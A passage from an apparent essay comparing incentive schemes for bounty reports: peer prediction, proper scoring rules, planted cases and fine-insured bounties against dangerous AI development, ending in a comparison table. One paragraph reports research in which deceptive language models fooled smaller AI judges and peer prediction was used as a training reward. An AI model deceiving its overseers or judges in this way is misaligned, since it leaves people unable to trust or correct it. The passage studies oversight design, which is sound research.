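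People have also ended up in the uninformative equilibria in practice. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) had online participants play a repeated game with peer-prediction payments. Many learned to coordinate on uninformative reports, even when honest reports would have paid better. Without peer-prediction payments, most people told the truth. So introducing these payments could make things worse for a payer whose accusers are already fairly honest.

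Recent tests with language models have been more encouraging. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) scored written reviews by using a model to estimate how well one review predicts another. Among reviews of machine-learning papers, those by humans scored higher on average than those by GPT-4, which scored higher than those by GPT-3.5. This is evidence that the scores track quality, but not that reviewers paid according to their scores would stay honest.

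Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction as a training reward. They recovered most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost in earlier training, using a model with only 135 million parameters to compute the reward. In their tests, AI judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times. However, the models were answering questions, not accusing anyone. Comparing reports would help least if the models were all copies of a system with the same hidden fault, which these were not.

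### Letting fines pay for the bounties

With *fine-insured bounties*, a court decides whether an accusation is true, and the offender's fine goes to whoever exposed the offence. In the version associated with the economist Robin Hanson, potential offenders must carry insurance that covers the fine, since many couldn't pay it themselves. The insurer then has a reason to charge risky clients more and to contest false accusations. *The Catches*, on the website Extinction Bounties, advocates using these bounties against dangerous AI development, among other things, but concedes three serious problems.

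Bounties can fail when the accuser and the accused collude. In one example, a bounty hunter discovers that a laboratory is secretly training a dangerous model. The laboratory would be fined $50 million, of which the hunter would receive $10 million, so it offers the hunter $15 million for silence. Both gain from any bribe between $10 million and $50 million. Paying the hunter the whole fine, as Becker and Stigler argued for police, would mean that no bribe could benefit both sides, but it would also make framing someone five times as profitable. Having more potential accusers may work better. If six people could each report the laboratory, bribing them all would cost more than $60 million, which exceeds the fine.

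Extinction Bounties also warns of false tips, but argues that paying only for proven convictions strongly discourages them. The London rewards were also paid only on conviction. If a court convicts 2% of innocent defendants, a false accusation with a $10 million bounty is worth $200,000 on average. Anyone who can file one for less will profit on average unless failed accusations are penalized. If filing costs nothing, the penalty must be a little over $204,000 to deter a false accusation. The insurer's lawyers might lower the 2% rate, but a well-rehearsed gang of accusers could raise it.

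The third problem is that vague rules and huge fines may lead researchers to avoid useful work close to the legal limit, including work on AI safety. A bounty hunter has no reason to care about this loss. Clearer rules would help, but somebody has to write them before anyone knows which experiments are dangerous.

None of these designs is a complete defence, but several work well together. A bounty could require a working reproducer, limit how many reports a newcomer can have open, and use salaried staff to check severity. In the table, "manufactured faults" are real faults that someone creates to report them.

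| Design | Flagging everything | Convincing false claims | Inflated severity | Manufactured faults | True reports it may lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty or deposit | Stops it if large enough | Only if the reviewer sees through them | Only if exaggeration counts as failure | No | Those from people who are unsure or short of money |
| Reputation or rate limit | Stops it unless people can open new accounts | Partly | Partly | No | Those from newcomers, or above the limit |
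| Working proof | Mostly | Mostly | Only if the proof must show the harm | No | Faults that are hard to reproduce |
| AI Cyber Challenge's multiplier | Mostly, once errors add up | No | No | No | Few, because early mistakes cost little |
| Planted cases | Exposes it | Exposes some of them | Only if the payer knows the severity | No | Faults unlike the planted ones |
| Fixed pay with random checks | Removes the reward | Removes the reward | Removes the reward | Removes the reward | Faults that take extra effort to find |
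| Proper scoring rule | Yes, if the accuser can't avoid losses | No, if they fool the reviewer | Only if the rule also scores severity | No | Faults that take more effort than the score repays |
| Peer prediction | Yes, if it corrects for chance agreement | No, if accusers share the same false cues | No, if accusers all exaggerate | No | Faults that only one accuser can see |
| Fine-insured bounty | Only with a penalty for false tips | Only if the court sees through them | Only if the court does | No | Those an offender can pay to suppress |
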